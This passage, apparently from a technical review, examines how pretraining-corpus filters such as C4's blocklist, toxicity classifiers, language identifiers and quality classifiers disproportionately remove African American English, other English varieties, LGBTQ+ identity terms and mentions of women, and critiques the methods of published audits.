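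Deas and colleagues conclude that all of these corpora under-represent the dialect relative to US demographics. This reasonably describes the corpora but is weak evidence about their filters. Not all African Americans speak the dialect, as Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, and those who do may write much of what they publish in standard English. The dialect's share of even an unfiltered corpus could therefore be far below the Black share of the US population.

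Most of the corpora differ in both their sources and their filters, so either could explain a low share of the dialect. RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, has the highest share. This fits with filters removing the dialect, but it is only one case.

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison, because Penedo and colleagues made the second by filtering the first with an educational classifier. The share of pages labelled as African American English falls from about 0.028% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the classifier kept these pages at about a thirtieth of the rate at which it kept pages overall. This ratio is approximate because the FineWeb figure comes from a sample. C4's blocklist cut the dialect's share by only a third. The larger uncertainty is what the labelled pages contain, since an educational filter would reject song lyrics and lists of search terms,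 whoever wrote them.

### What native speakers found

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge 1,054 of the pages that the model had labelled. About three quarters came from the finished C4 and the rest from pages that the blocklist had removed. The judges rated each page on a four-point scale for whether any part of it had features of the dialect, natural-sounding or not. Where they rated the same pages, their agreement on this question was good, with a kappa of 0.75 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

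| Model's score | C4 pages with that score | Texts judged (approximate) | Share with features of the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 105 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 160 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 315 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 370 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 105 | 23.0% |

The model's precision is about 42% when weighted by the number of pages in each band. More than half of the pages that scored at least 0.5 had no dialect feature that the judges could identify.

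Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the precision from 42% to about 30% and discards 98% of the pages, although a higher cutoff would normally reduce the share of false matches. The drop in precision is too large to be chance, even though the first and last bands had only about 100 judged texts each. Earlier studies often used a cutoff of 0.8, as did Deas and colleagues when they chose web text for their test of 16 filters.

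The judges saw only pages that scored 0.5 or higher, and such pages make up at most about a fifth of the C4 counts. The other pages got the label because African American English had the highest of four low scores, and nobody has checked how many of them are in the dialect. Precision rises as the score falls across the five bands, but extending that trend below 0.5 would be a guess. The judges also did not look at pages that the model labelled White-aligned, so the number of dialect pages it misses is unknown.

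A page can have features of the dialect even if its author doesn't speak it. The judges thought that 51% of the pages in the finished C4 with such features were probably not written by a native speaker. Of these, 70% seemed to them not to be written by a human. The others included posts by company social media accounts that imitated the dialect and forum posts that exaggerated it. Combining the two results suggests that only about a fifth of the pages scoring 0.5 or more are dialect writing by native speakers. That estimate may be somewhat too low, because judges make mistakes. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, judges rated 21% of texts that people really had written in the dialect as unnatural or probably not human.

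These errors may make the blocklist's effect look smaller than it is. Deas and colleagues found that genuine dialect was more common among the labelled pages the blocklist removed than among those it kept. If that holds for all the labelled pages, the removal rate for real dialect pages is higher than the 37% or 42% measured for labelled pages. But only about 260 of the judged texts were removed pages, and all of the judged texts scored at least 0.5, so this is weak evidence about the direction of the error.

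### Why a model of tweets misreads web pages

Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as "Lil Wayne". One page urged visitors, in broken English, to download Trippie Redd songs. Such pages use the vocabulary of Black music but are not written in a dialect. Blodgett and colleagues had also removed this kind of text from the training data when they excluded links, hashtags and popular accounts. The model was therefore trained on people chatting about rappers, with few examples of advertisements for rap downloads.

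This may also explain why precision is worst at the highest scores. A long page of ordinary prose, even in the dialect, contains many words that people everywhere use, such as "the" and "of". A list of rappers and song titles has hardly any, so it is more likely than a real conversation or story to have 90% of its words assigned to the African American topic.

Song lyrics are a harder case because many do have features of the dialect. Deas and colleagues searched the labelled pages for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. They found at least one on nearly 15% of the labelled pages before the blocklist was applied and 12% after. They regard these figures as minimums because the comparison misses censored words, altered spellings and songs outside the collection. However, some matches could be common phrases. Even a lyrics page that correctly matches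 the dialect can be poor evidence about ordinary writing, because the person who posted it usually didn't write it and performers often stylise their language.

The model also mislabels other varieties as African American English. It has only four topics, none of them for creoles. Deas and colleagues quote a mislabelled passage of Hawaiian Creole that has "dat" for "that" and "da" for "the". Blodgett and colleagues used spellings with "d" for "th", among other spellings, to validate the African American topic, so the mistake is understandable. Another quoted text, which Deas and colleagues list as a hip-hop lyric, has the line "Catch am, catch am!" and looks like West African Pidgin.

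The average training tweet had 9.4 words, while the average C4 document has more than 400 and may mix an article with menus, comments and advertisements. A single score for the whole page can't show that one comment is in the dialect. The vocabulary also dates from 2013, six years before the crawl behind C4, and slang spreads beyond the dialect over time. "Brotha" had already lost its connection with the dialect when Blodgett and colleagues tested it, and the same has probably happened to other words since.

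It is hard to tell which websites the labelled pages come from. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the pages' addresses to a list of about 99,000 popular sites. Most of the matches were entertainment sites, and many of the rest were classed as technology, which includes social media and forums.

### Detecting grammar

The other approach is to look for the dialect's grammatical constructions, which depend less on subject matter than vocabulary does. The simplest method is a set of search patterns. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) used several to gather examples of the dialect. The pattern for a zero copula, as in "he working", is "he", "she", "we" or "they" followed by a word ending in "ing". It would also match "did he bring the keys" and miss "she at work". For habitual "be", a program that labels parts of speech checks that no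 auxiliary verb comes earlier in the clause, so the pattern accepts "he be eating" and rejects "should he be eating?" An auditor can use such patterns to collect candidates for a person to read, but can't rely on them to count pages.

Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*, trained a detector on sentences that are nearly identical except for the grammatical feature being detected. For example, "I be out at my bus stop every day" has habitual "be", whereas "I'll be out at my bus stop every day" does not. Because the sentences share most of their words, the detector has to learn the grammar instead of the topic. To create these sets, a program makes small edits to sentences that have the feature, using word sequences common in the target collection, and a person decides which edited versions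 still have it. The researchers then used the sets to adapt BERT, a small language model, to label each feature separately as present or absent.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) contains the newest test of this detector. It compared the detector's output with a linguist's labels for five features in 100 segments of interviews with African American speakers. The detector's average precision was 0.78, and its average recall, the share of real cases it found, was 0.70. It did very well on habitual "be", with 0.92 on both measures. For the zero copula, precision was 0.72 and recall 0.70. The detector found only 43% of the segments with a missing "-s", as in "when he come down here".

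The detector is probably less accurate on web pages than it was in those results. Its training data came from the same collection of interviews, and 30 of the 100 segments had a zero copula. The feature is much rarer in a web corpus, so a larger share of detections is likely to be false. Headlines are another likely source of error because they often drop "is" as a matter of style, as in "Mayor angry over budget", and people don't talk that way in interviews.

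Large language models may do better. De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model from April 2025, reached an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.98 when it reasoned before answering. It found every segment with a zero copula, but its precision on that feature was 0.68, slightly below the older detector's. It wrongly flagged phrases such as "we was" as missing a verb. The researchers asked about one feature at a time and took the majority of five answers. This required 25 queries per segment, which would be very expensive for hundreds of millions of pages. All of these figures depend on labels from one linguist who was not a native speaker of the dialect.

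Deas and colleagues ran Masis and colleagues' detector on C4, but only on pages that the dialect model had labelled as African American English or scored above 0.3 for it. The results therefore cover only the pages that model selected, and probably still miss pages that use the dialect's grammar in standard spelling. Before blocklist filtering, the zero copula was the most common of the 17 features, and double negatives were also frequent. Inverted negatives, as in "don't nobody know", and plurals without "-s" were rare, though both are fairly common in speech.

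All 17 features were less common after blocklist filtering. Deas and colleagues take this as support for the finding that the blocklist disproportionately removes the dialect. But page length could explain some of the drop. They counted a page as having a feature if the detector found it anywhere on the page, so long pages were more likely to count, and the blocklist removes long pages more often than short ones.

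The relative frequency of the features also changed. The zero copula was no longer the most common feature and became much rarer in the finished C4, while some others declined less. Deas and colleagues suggest that the blocklist may affect speakers of the dialect differently depending on their region or class, since these groups use its features at different rates. Length explains this change less well, because it should reduce all the features to some extent. But the blocklist may have removed one kind of page, such as explicit lyrics, in which the zero copula is especially common. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to compare the features within a single kind of page, such as forum posts, before and after the blocklist.

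## Testing filters on text of known dialect

An auditor can also test a filter on a collection whose dialect is already established, which removes the need to search a web corpus for pages in that dialect or to use a dialect model. The auditor runs the filter on this collection and on a reference collection, then compares the two removal rates. For example, if a filter removes 150 of 1,000 transcripts of African American speakers and 50 of 1,000 transcripts of white speakers from the same city, the removal gap is 10 percentage points.

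This design requires the filter but not the crawl, so it works even if the corpus builder never released the removed text. Its weak point is the pair of collections, which should differ in dialect but otherwise be as similar as possible. The pairs used in the published tests fall some way short of that.

### Where the labels come from

TwitterAAE is the collection of tweets that Blodgett and colleagues released with their dialect model, which they also used to label the tweets. For one version, they picked users for whom the model put the African American topic at 80% or more and the Hispanic and Asian topics below 5% combined. They kept all of those users' tweets, about 830,000, and built a White-aligned set of 7.3 million in the same way. Because the label describes the user, a tweet that a user in the first group wrote in standard English still counts as African American English.

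Other researchers select individual tweets that score above 0.8, which introduces different errors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) selected 10,000 tweets for each dialect this way, but two of its printed examples reveal little about dialect. "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head", scored 0.90 for African American English, and a tweet celebrating a college football title scored 0.975 for White-aligned English.

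A cutoff of 0.8 also excludes a lot of real African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) ran the model on a set of texts in that dialect, and their average score was 0.39 for the African American category and 0.34 for the white one. More than half of the texts must have scored below 0.8 for the African American category, because otherwise that average would have been at least 0.40.

The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) consists of transcribed interviews with African American speakers. Its label is much more reliable because it is based on who was speaking rather than on a model's prediction. But some parts of the interviews have no features of the dialect, and the transcripts contain few of the spellings and slang terms that are common in tweets.

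Hip-hop lyrics have only a genre label. Besides the problem of stylised performance, people who speak other varieties rap too.

### The test of 16 filters

Deas and colleagues used all of these sources, along with web pages from RedPajama-v2, the lightly filtered corpus.

| Text | Documents | Average length | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, African American English | Same number as White-aligned | 510 | Dialect model, 0.8 or above |
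| Web pages, White-aligned English | Same number as African American English | 785 | Dialect model, 0.8 or above |
| Interviews (CORAAL) | 11,787 | 60 | Recorded speakers |
| Hip-hop lyrics | 10,000 | 441 | Music genre |
| Tweets (TwitterAAE) | 50,000 | 20 | Dialect model |

The lengths are probably in tokens. The filters include a language identifier, Dolma's toxicity classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and several quality classifiers trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books or Reddit-linked pages from ordinary web text. Deas and colleagues had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions. Their list has 13 entries, but one of them, QuRating, uses a language model to rate pages on four criteria, which apparently brings the total to 16. Several of the others share training data, so the 16 filters are not independent of each other.

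On the web pages, all but three of the filters gave African American English the lower average score. Two of those three use Wikipedia as their example of good text, but that can't fully explain the exceptions, because at least two other filters trained partly on Wikipedia scored African American English lower. One possible reason for the exceptions is that the pages labelled as African American English include many lists of artists and songs, which are as full of names as an encyclopaedia article.

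The main problem with this half of the experiment is that it still relies on the dialect model's labels. Native speakers found features of the dialect in only about 30% of the C4 pages that scored this high. If the RedPajama-v2 pages are similar, most of the "African American English" in this test is something else, and much of it may be keyword spam, which a good filter should mark down. The result is still evidence of how filters treat the pages that dialect audits count, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat the dialect.

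The White-aligned pages were also about 50% longer on average. An auditor could reduce this problem by pairing pages of similar length from the same kind of site.

The standardised scores aren't removal rates either, and dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference look large. Suppose a language identifier gives White-aligned pages an average English probability of 0.99 and African American English pages an average of 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap is one standard deviation, but a filter with FineWeb's cutoff of 0.65 might remove nothing from either group. With a cutoff of 0.99, it could remove most of the African American English pages.

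Statistical significance doesn't settle the matter, because with samples this large even a tiny difference between averages will be significant.

The other half of the experiment compared the interviews, tweets and lyrics with one another. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. All three sources are meant to represent African American English, so these results show that how a filter scores the dialect depends heavily on the kind of text. They don't measure a gap between dialects, because none of the sources has a White-aligned counterpart.

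Spelling is a more likely cause of the order than length, since the interview transcripts are spelled more like ordinary prose. Length alone doesn't explain it because the interview passages, which did best, are longer than the tweets but much shorter than the lyrics. Profanity and repeated chorus lines could also make the lyrics do worse.

Genre can distort a filter's scores even where dialect plays no part. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) applied a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text to old books and newspapers. The classifier tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and it was too sensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". A researcher who compares interviews from one group with web pages from another could easily mistake an effect like this for dialect bias.

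The tweets are also difficult to use because they are so short. Dolma excluded all Reddit comments under 500 characters, a rule that would remove tweet-length text in any dialect.

### Toxicity classifiers

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) checked their own toxicity filter for dialect bias. They had trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for obscene content, on the Jigsaw dataset of forum comments that people had tagged as insulting, threatening, obscene and so on. To test the classifiers, they collected comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries, kept the forums with more than 50,000 comments, and compared the share of comments flagged for each country. At every threshold, the shares for any two countries differed by less than five percentage points, which they took to suggest "little to no bias".

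That conclusion is too generous, because a five-point difference is small only if the classifiers flag a lot of text. At the threshold Dolma used, they removed just 5.5% to 7.3% of the web data. A filter could remove 5% of one country's comments and 9.9% of another's, almost twice the share, and still pass the test.

The test also rests on two assumptions, which Soldaini and colleagues state. The first is that most people who comment in a country's forum live in that country and speak its variety of English. They call the result a "crude proxy" for dialect. The second is that each forum has about the same share of truly toxic comments. If one forum has a larger share than another, a fair classifier could flag them at different rates, and a biased classifier could flag them at the same rate.

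The comparison covered national varieties, so its results do not apply to African American English. Dolma's toxicity classifier was among the filters that gave African American English the worse average score on Deas and colleagues' web pages. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier can treat Canadian and Australian comments alike and still penalise a dialect within the United States.

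Ghimire tested a larger classifier that was also trained on the Jigsaw comments. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for tweets labelled as African American English and 0.148 for White-aligned tweets. At every threshold between the extremes, it flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets.

Ghimire calls these flags false positives, but that assumes all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and nobody read them to check. The average obscenity scores were 0.186 and 0.077, so some of the gap may come from the classifier reacting to profanity in casual tweets rather than to the dialect itself. A corpus filter would remove the flagged tweets either way, so the removal gap is real for this sample.

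Ghimire also reports that the average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high for African American English. Both averages are very small (0.046 and 0.005), so this ratio could correspond to few removals.

### Language identifiers

A filter that mistakes African American English for a foreign language removes it however polite or well written it is. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor ran four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets from 2013. They had noticed that identifiers do worse on short texts, so they drew 2,500 tweets for each dialect in each of four length bands. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of African American English tweets that the identifier classified as English, and the second is the percentage for White-aligned tweets.

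| Identifier | Up to 5 words | 6 to 10 | 11 to 15 | Over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter's own | 54.0 / 73.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The dialect labels again come from the dialect model, but this matters less here because an identifier that rejects a tweet is usually wrong, whatever the tweet's dialect. Blodgett and O'Connor looked through hundreds of the tweets and found that nearly all of them, in both groups, were English.

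Twitter's identifier kept 54.0% of the shortest tweets in African American English and 73.7% of those in White-aligned English, a retention ratio of 0.73. About 42% of all the African American English tweets were this short. Above 15 words the gaps were small, and Twitter's identifier kept slightly more of the African American English tweets. Even with a small gap, the failure rates can differ by a large ratio. With langid.py, an open-source program, 3.8% of the longest African American English tweets failed the check, 19 times the 0.2% rate for the longest White-aligned tweets.

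The identifiers can also assign a very high probability to the wrong language. Langid.py classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with a probability above 99.9%, possibly because "af" and "den" are common Danish words. Lowering the cutoff for English would not keep a text like that in the corpus.

Researchers have since built language identifiers designed to handle dialect. Blodgett and colleagues had already proposed combining a standard identifier with their dialect model. *AfroLID* (2022), a paper on identifying African languages, describes EquiLID, a 2017 neural network designed to recognise dialect and short social media posts. The large English corpora have generally used fastText instead, and the language identifier was among the filters that gave African American English a lower score in the test by Deas and colleagues.

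It is unclear how many web pages this removes. The average C4 page is far longer than a tweet, and the 2017 results suggest that identifiers make few mistakes at that length. The risk is probably greatest for short comments and for corpora with a strict cutoff.

### Perplexity filters

Some quality filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The builder trains a small model on Wikipedia and treats pages that it predicts badly as low in quality. Dolma's builders processed their web pages with a pipeline that sorts pages into three groups by perplexity, and only 21.9% of the content fell into the most Wikipedia-like group. Keeping only that group would remove the other 78%.

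Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, measured how well nine language models predict reasoning questions in African American English and in standard English, using translations of the same questions. All nine predicted the dialect less well. Their loss per token was 0.56 higher on average, which makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 75% higher (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). The increase in perplexity ranged from about 60% to 93% across the models.

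Yang didn't test a filter, and the nine models are far larger than those corpus builders use to score pages. But those smaller models are usually trained on Wikipedia, which contains very little dialect, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. A perplexity filter probably removes more African American English, though these results can't show how much more.

### Indian, Nigerian, Singaporean and second-language English

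Most of the world's English speakers live outside the United States and Britain, but there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that runs pretraining filters on Indian, Nigerian, Singaporean or second-language English. The closest recent result, again on perplexity, comes from *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which converted exam-style questions into several dialects and scored them with a model trained on FineWeb. Perplexity rose substantially, most of all for Singaporean English. However, the study used converted questions rather than text written by Singaporeans.

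The best direct test is still Soldaini and colleagues' 2024 test of Dolma's language filter. They used the International Corpus of English (ICE), a collection of spoken and written English gathered by local experts, in a version that covered nine countries. With Dolma's cutoff of 0.5, the fastText language identifier kept every document from every country. With a cutoff of 0.90 it kept a majority, so it must have removed some.

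This result is encouraging for Dolma's filter, but the test was fairly easy. ICE samples are typically around 2,000 words long and come mostly from educated adults. A forum post that mixes English with Hindi or Nigerian Pidgin is much more likely to fall below the cutoff. The result also doesn't apply to C4, which used a different identifier with a cutoff of 0.99.

An auditor could extend this test to other filters fairly easily because the text already exists. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study that trained models on ICE, lists about 1.6 million tokens of cleaned text for India, 1.5 million for the Philippines, 1.4 million for Singapore and 1.3 million for Nigeria. Much of it is transcribed speech, so the auditor should compare texts of the same type, such as Nigerian student essays with British ones. ICE was designed for such comparisons, so each country's team collected similar types of text.

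British English has had more attention. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six training corpora. American spellings made up 75% of the total in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb, both filtered web corpora. These shares don't show whether filtering contributed, since American spellings may be just as dominant on the unfiltered web. Counting the same pairs before and after each filter would show whether it changed the balance. Nayeem and Rafiei also assembled 750 news passages from HuffPost and 750 from the BBC to test their method, and an auditor could run a filter on these passages unchanged.

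### How much dialect the crawl contained

Running a filter on text of known dialect can measure the share of each dialect it removes, for example 20% of one and 10% of another. This test alone can't show how many pages the filter removed from a real corpus, because that also depends on how many pages in each dialect the crawl contained. At a 20% removal rate, the filter would remove 200 pages if the crawl had 1,000 in that dialect, and 200,000 if it had a million.

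The overall removal rate depends just as much on the mix of text types. Suppose a filter removes 15% of forum posts in a dialect and 40% of song lyrics. If lyrics make up 10% of the dialect's pages in the crawl and forum posts the rest, the overall removal rate is 17.5%. If lyrics make up 90%, it is 37.5%. The auditor can measure the rate for each text type precisely and still not know which overall rate is right. To find out, someone has to search the crawl for the dialect, which introduces labelling errors.

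The favourable scores for interviews may make little difference in practice because, as Deas and colleagues point out, transcripts like CORAAL's are not widely available online. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's presence in training data more than the filters do.

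## Counting identity terms and named people

The dialect tests measure how filters treat the way a group writes. An auditor can learn how filters treat writing about a group by searching a crawl for words that name the group, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", or for the names of people whose gender and origin are publicly known. Both searches can cover a very large number of pages without the auditor having to guess who wrote them.

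### Searching for identity terms

The auditor chooses the terms, finds every page that contains one, and compares the removal rate of those pages with that of the remaining pages. The auditor usually searches with a regular expression, a pattern that can match several forms of a word at once. For example, "latin[oax]s?" matches "latino", "latina", "latinx" and their plurals.

Dodge and colleagues wrote 22 patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured the link between each one and removal by C4's blocklist. The patterns cover Christians, Jews and Muslims but not Hindus or Buddhists, and omit "Hispanic", "queer" and every term for disability or age. The audit can't detect a gap for a group that the patterns don't name.

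"Lesbian" had the strongest link with removal, followed by "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". "European", "white", "straight" and "Christian" had the weakest. Dodge and colleagues chart the pointwise mutual information but don't give the base of the logarithm or the number of pages behind each bar, so readers can rank the terms but can't calculate the removal rates.

Some terms for the same group are far apart in this ranking. "Heterosexual" is third from the top and "straight" third from the bottom. "Male" and "female" both rank above "man" and "woman", and "Caucasian" ranks above "white". The blocklist has no information about anyone's orientation or race, so these differences must come from the kinds of page on which each word appears. "Heterosexual" appears mostly in discussions of sexuality, which often contain listed words. "Straight" also appears in driving directions.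 The pattern for "Latino" and "Latina" ranks above every other ethnic term, possibly because pornography sites use "Latina" as a category.

### Harmless pages among the removals

Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents for each of the two top terms. (They mention only "50 documents", but their percentages give whole numbers of documents only if they read 50 per term.) They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents (95% interval 13% to 35%) and 36% of the "gay" documents (24% to 50%) to be "non-offensive or non-sexual". Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The quoted phrase could also cover sexual pages that aren't offensive, so the share that is neither offensive nor sexual may be lower.

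Most of the removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual. Only 31% of all the documents that the blocklist removed fell into largely sexual clusters. Pornography probably explains part of the two words' high ranking, and an auditor can estimate how much by comparing only harmless pages.

Suppose the blocklist removes 400 of 1,000 pages that mention "lesbian" and 76 of every 1,000 pages overall, so the ratio of removal rates is 5.3. If 22% of the 400 removed pages are harmless, and all 600 surviving pages are too, the blocklist removed 88 of 688 harmless pages, or 12.8%. For the corpus as a whole, if everything outside the sexual clusters counts as harmless, it removed about 52 of 976 harmless pages, or 5.4%. The ratio for harmless pages is then 2.4, which is less than half of 5.3 but still a clear gap. The real ratio could be quite different, because the 40% removal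 rate is invented and clustering is a much cruder test than reading. An auditor could measure it by having people read samples of both the removed and the surviving pages.

The word "sex" on C4's list may account for many of the harmless pages removed. A program that treats a hyphen as a break between words will find it in "same-sex marriage". A page on gay couples' marriage rights could hardly avoid the word, unlike a page on marriage law in general.

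The list was originally made for search suggestions, which helps to explain such removals. On the page that accompanies it, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the stock photo company Shutterstock gives its test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company calls the choice subjective and invites anyone to add words.

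### Filters that react to the term itself

An identity term can be linked to removal because it appears on the same pages as blocklisted words, or because the term itself triggers the filter. The two causes need different fixes, so an auditor should find out which is happening.

Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, compared 12 lists of offensive words with 115 terms for gender and sexual minorities, 28 of which they classed as pejorative. C4's blocklist contains 5 of those 28 and none of the other 87, so it never removed a page merely for containing "gay" or "lesbian". When it removed a page with either word, some other word was the cause, perhaps a quoted slur or a word for a sexual act.

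Other lists do contain ordinary identity terms. One from Carnegie Mellon University has 14 of the 87, and across the 12 lists "gay" and "queer" appear more often than some plain obscenities. A filter that removes every page containing a listed word would remove 100% of pages that mention "gay" if the word were on its list, and reading the list would reveal this faster than an audit. Ramesh and colleagues also checked the lists for consistency, for example whether one that includes a slur for gay men includes the equivalent slurs for lesbians and transgender people. A list that has only some of these slurs can create an unintended gap in removal rates between minorities.

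Toxicity classifiers can score a text as more toxic because it contains an identity term, even without a word list. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this to the training data, where comments that mention minorities are often labeled "toxic". If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, the classifier learns to associate the word with insults and gives "my gay uncle has retired" a higher toxicity score than "my uncle has retired".

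With a blocklist, an auditor can record which listed word caused each removal. A classifier's decision is harder to trace because it may depend on the identity term, the words around it, or both.

### Ambiguous words and unnamed majorities

Many identity terms have other meanings. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, reused the 22 patterns to audit a filter for captioned images from the web. The filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits its picture, and keeps the top 30% of pairs. They read samples of the captions and found that "black" and "white" mostly described clothes, so they dropped both terms. Dodge and colleagues kept them, and both ranked near the bottom. Some of the pages with these words were probably about black dresses or white walls, so the results for the two words are weak evidence about writing on Black or white people.

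The other patterns also match unrelated uses. "Trans" matches "trans fat", "male" and "female" match descriptions of electrical connectors, and "Christian" matches Christian Dior. These errors tend to pull a term's removal rate towards that of ordinary pages. For example, if 90% of the pages containing "straight" use it to mean "directly", the filter might remove 5% of those pages and 40% of the remaining pages, which concern sexual orientation. The measured removal rate for "straight" would then be 8.5%. Reading a few dozen matches for each term would catch the worst cases.

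LGBTQ+ terms again had the highest exclusion rates in Hong and colleagues' audit of CLIP filtering, which scores how well a caption matches its image. These terms can therefore be linked to removal even when the filter uses no blocklist or toxicity classifier. But the result applies to captions, and a caption containing the word "lesbian" could match its image badly for many reasons, including spam.

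The figures also show why an auditor should compare terms with one another instead of with the whole corpus. The filter kept 61% of the captions that mention "woman" or "women", about twice the overall rate of 30%. This gap doesn't show that the filter favours women, because the patterns are all English words. CLIP learned from English text, so the filter kept 48% of English captions, and any common English word would probably have a rate well above 30%.

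Word searches also miss much of the text about majority groups, because writers seldom name them. A profile of a straight white bank manager will usually mention neither his orientation nor his race, so a search doesn't count it as text about straight or white people. The pages that do use the word "heterosexual" aren't typical of text about straight people, which explains how a majority group can rank third from the top in C4. Comparing "gay" with "heterosexual" therefore doesn't show how a filter treats text about gay people compared with text about straight people. Public records partly solve this problem for gender and origin, because they list a man's gender as well as a woman's.

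### Linking names to Wikidata

Stranisci and Hardmeier used Wikidata to build a table of 10.8 million people with their gender, country of birth, citizenship, occupation and, for some, ethnic group. They then drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 crawl and searched the documents for mentions of those people.

Suppose a page reads "Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie signed copies of her novel". A program called spaCy marks the first three words as a person's name. The next step searches Wikipedia for the name and discards it if no article title is similar enough. Here it finds an article, which leads to a Wikidata record of a woman born in Nigeria, so the sentence counts as one mention of a "post-colonial woman". Stranisci and Hardmeier use "post-colonial", in contrast to "Western", roughly for people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries,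 such as African Americans.

Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. Men accounted for 79% of them and Western men alone for 67%. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each of the seven filters removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase (slurs) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
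| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women more than men is nearly right. The gap is clear in both origin groups for C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check. But Perspective removed the same share of post-colonial men and women, and its gap for Westerners is about four mentions per sample.

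The quality classifiers show the opposite pattern and affect the final corpus far more. Women make up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. C4's list alone would lower that to 21.2%, while the classifier that favours Reddit-linked pages would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give these classifiers little weight because they let through most of the text that other filters flag as harmful. That is a good reason not to use them as toxicity filters, but they still affect who remains in the corpus, and a pipeline with both kinds of filter could easily end up with a larger share of women than the crawl had. The researchers didn't break down the quality classifiers' removals by occupation, so it is unclear why men lost more.

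The differences by origin are less consistent. C4's list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners, while Hatebase removed a larger share. Hatebase's most frequent matches may explain its result. The top five were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Pages on the history of slavery would match "slave" regardless of the author's views, and they often name people of African descent. "Married to" presumably got into the list by mistake, and it would flag a sentence in almost any celebrity's biography.

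The five most frequent matches for C4's word list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and "Dick" is also a man's first name. A sentence about Dick Cheney counts as a mention of a Western man, and the filter removes it because of his first name. If there are many such sentences, they raise the removal rate for men, and the gap between women and men in sexual or abusive text is wider than the table shows.

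### How occupation affects the gap

Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five for Western women before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" was in the top five in the removed text but not before filtering. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the rest.

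A fairly small number of mentions of pornographic actors could account for the whole difference between the rates at which C4's list removed mentions of Western women and men. The list removed 4.2% of about 22,200 mentions of Western women, or roughly 930. At the men's rate of 2.3%, it would have removed about 510. If 430 of the women's mentions (less than 2%) were of pornographic actors and the list removed all of them, removing 2.3% of the rest would produce the observed total. The published results don't include the number of mentions for each occupation, and nobody has tested this possibility.

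An auditor could test this explanation by calculating the gap separately for each occupation, such as politicians, singers and athletes. If C4's list removes 1% of male politicians' mentions and 2% of female politicians', performers can't be the reason for that gap. If the gap disappears within every occupation, that would mean the list removes certain kinds of page and women appear on them more often. Women's mentions would still fall by the same amount, but changing how the filter handles women's names would not prevent this.

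### Famous people as a sample

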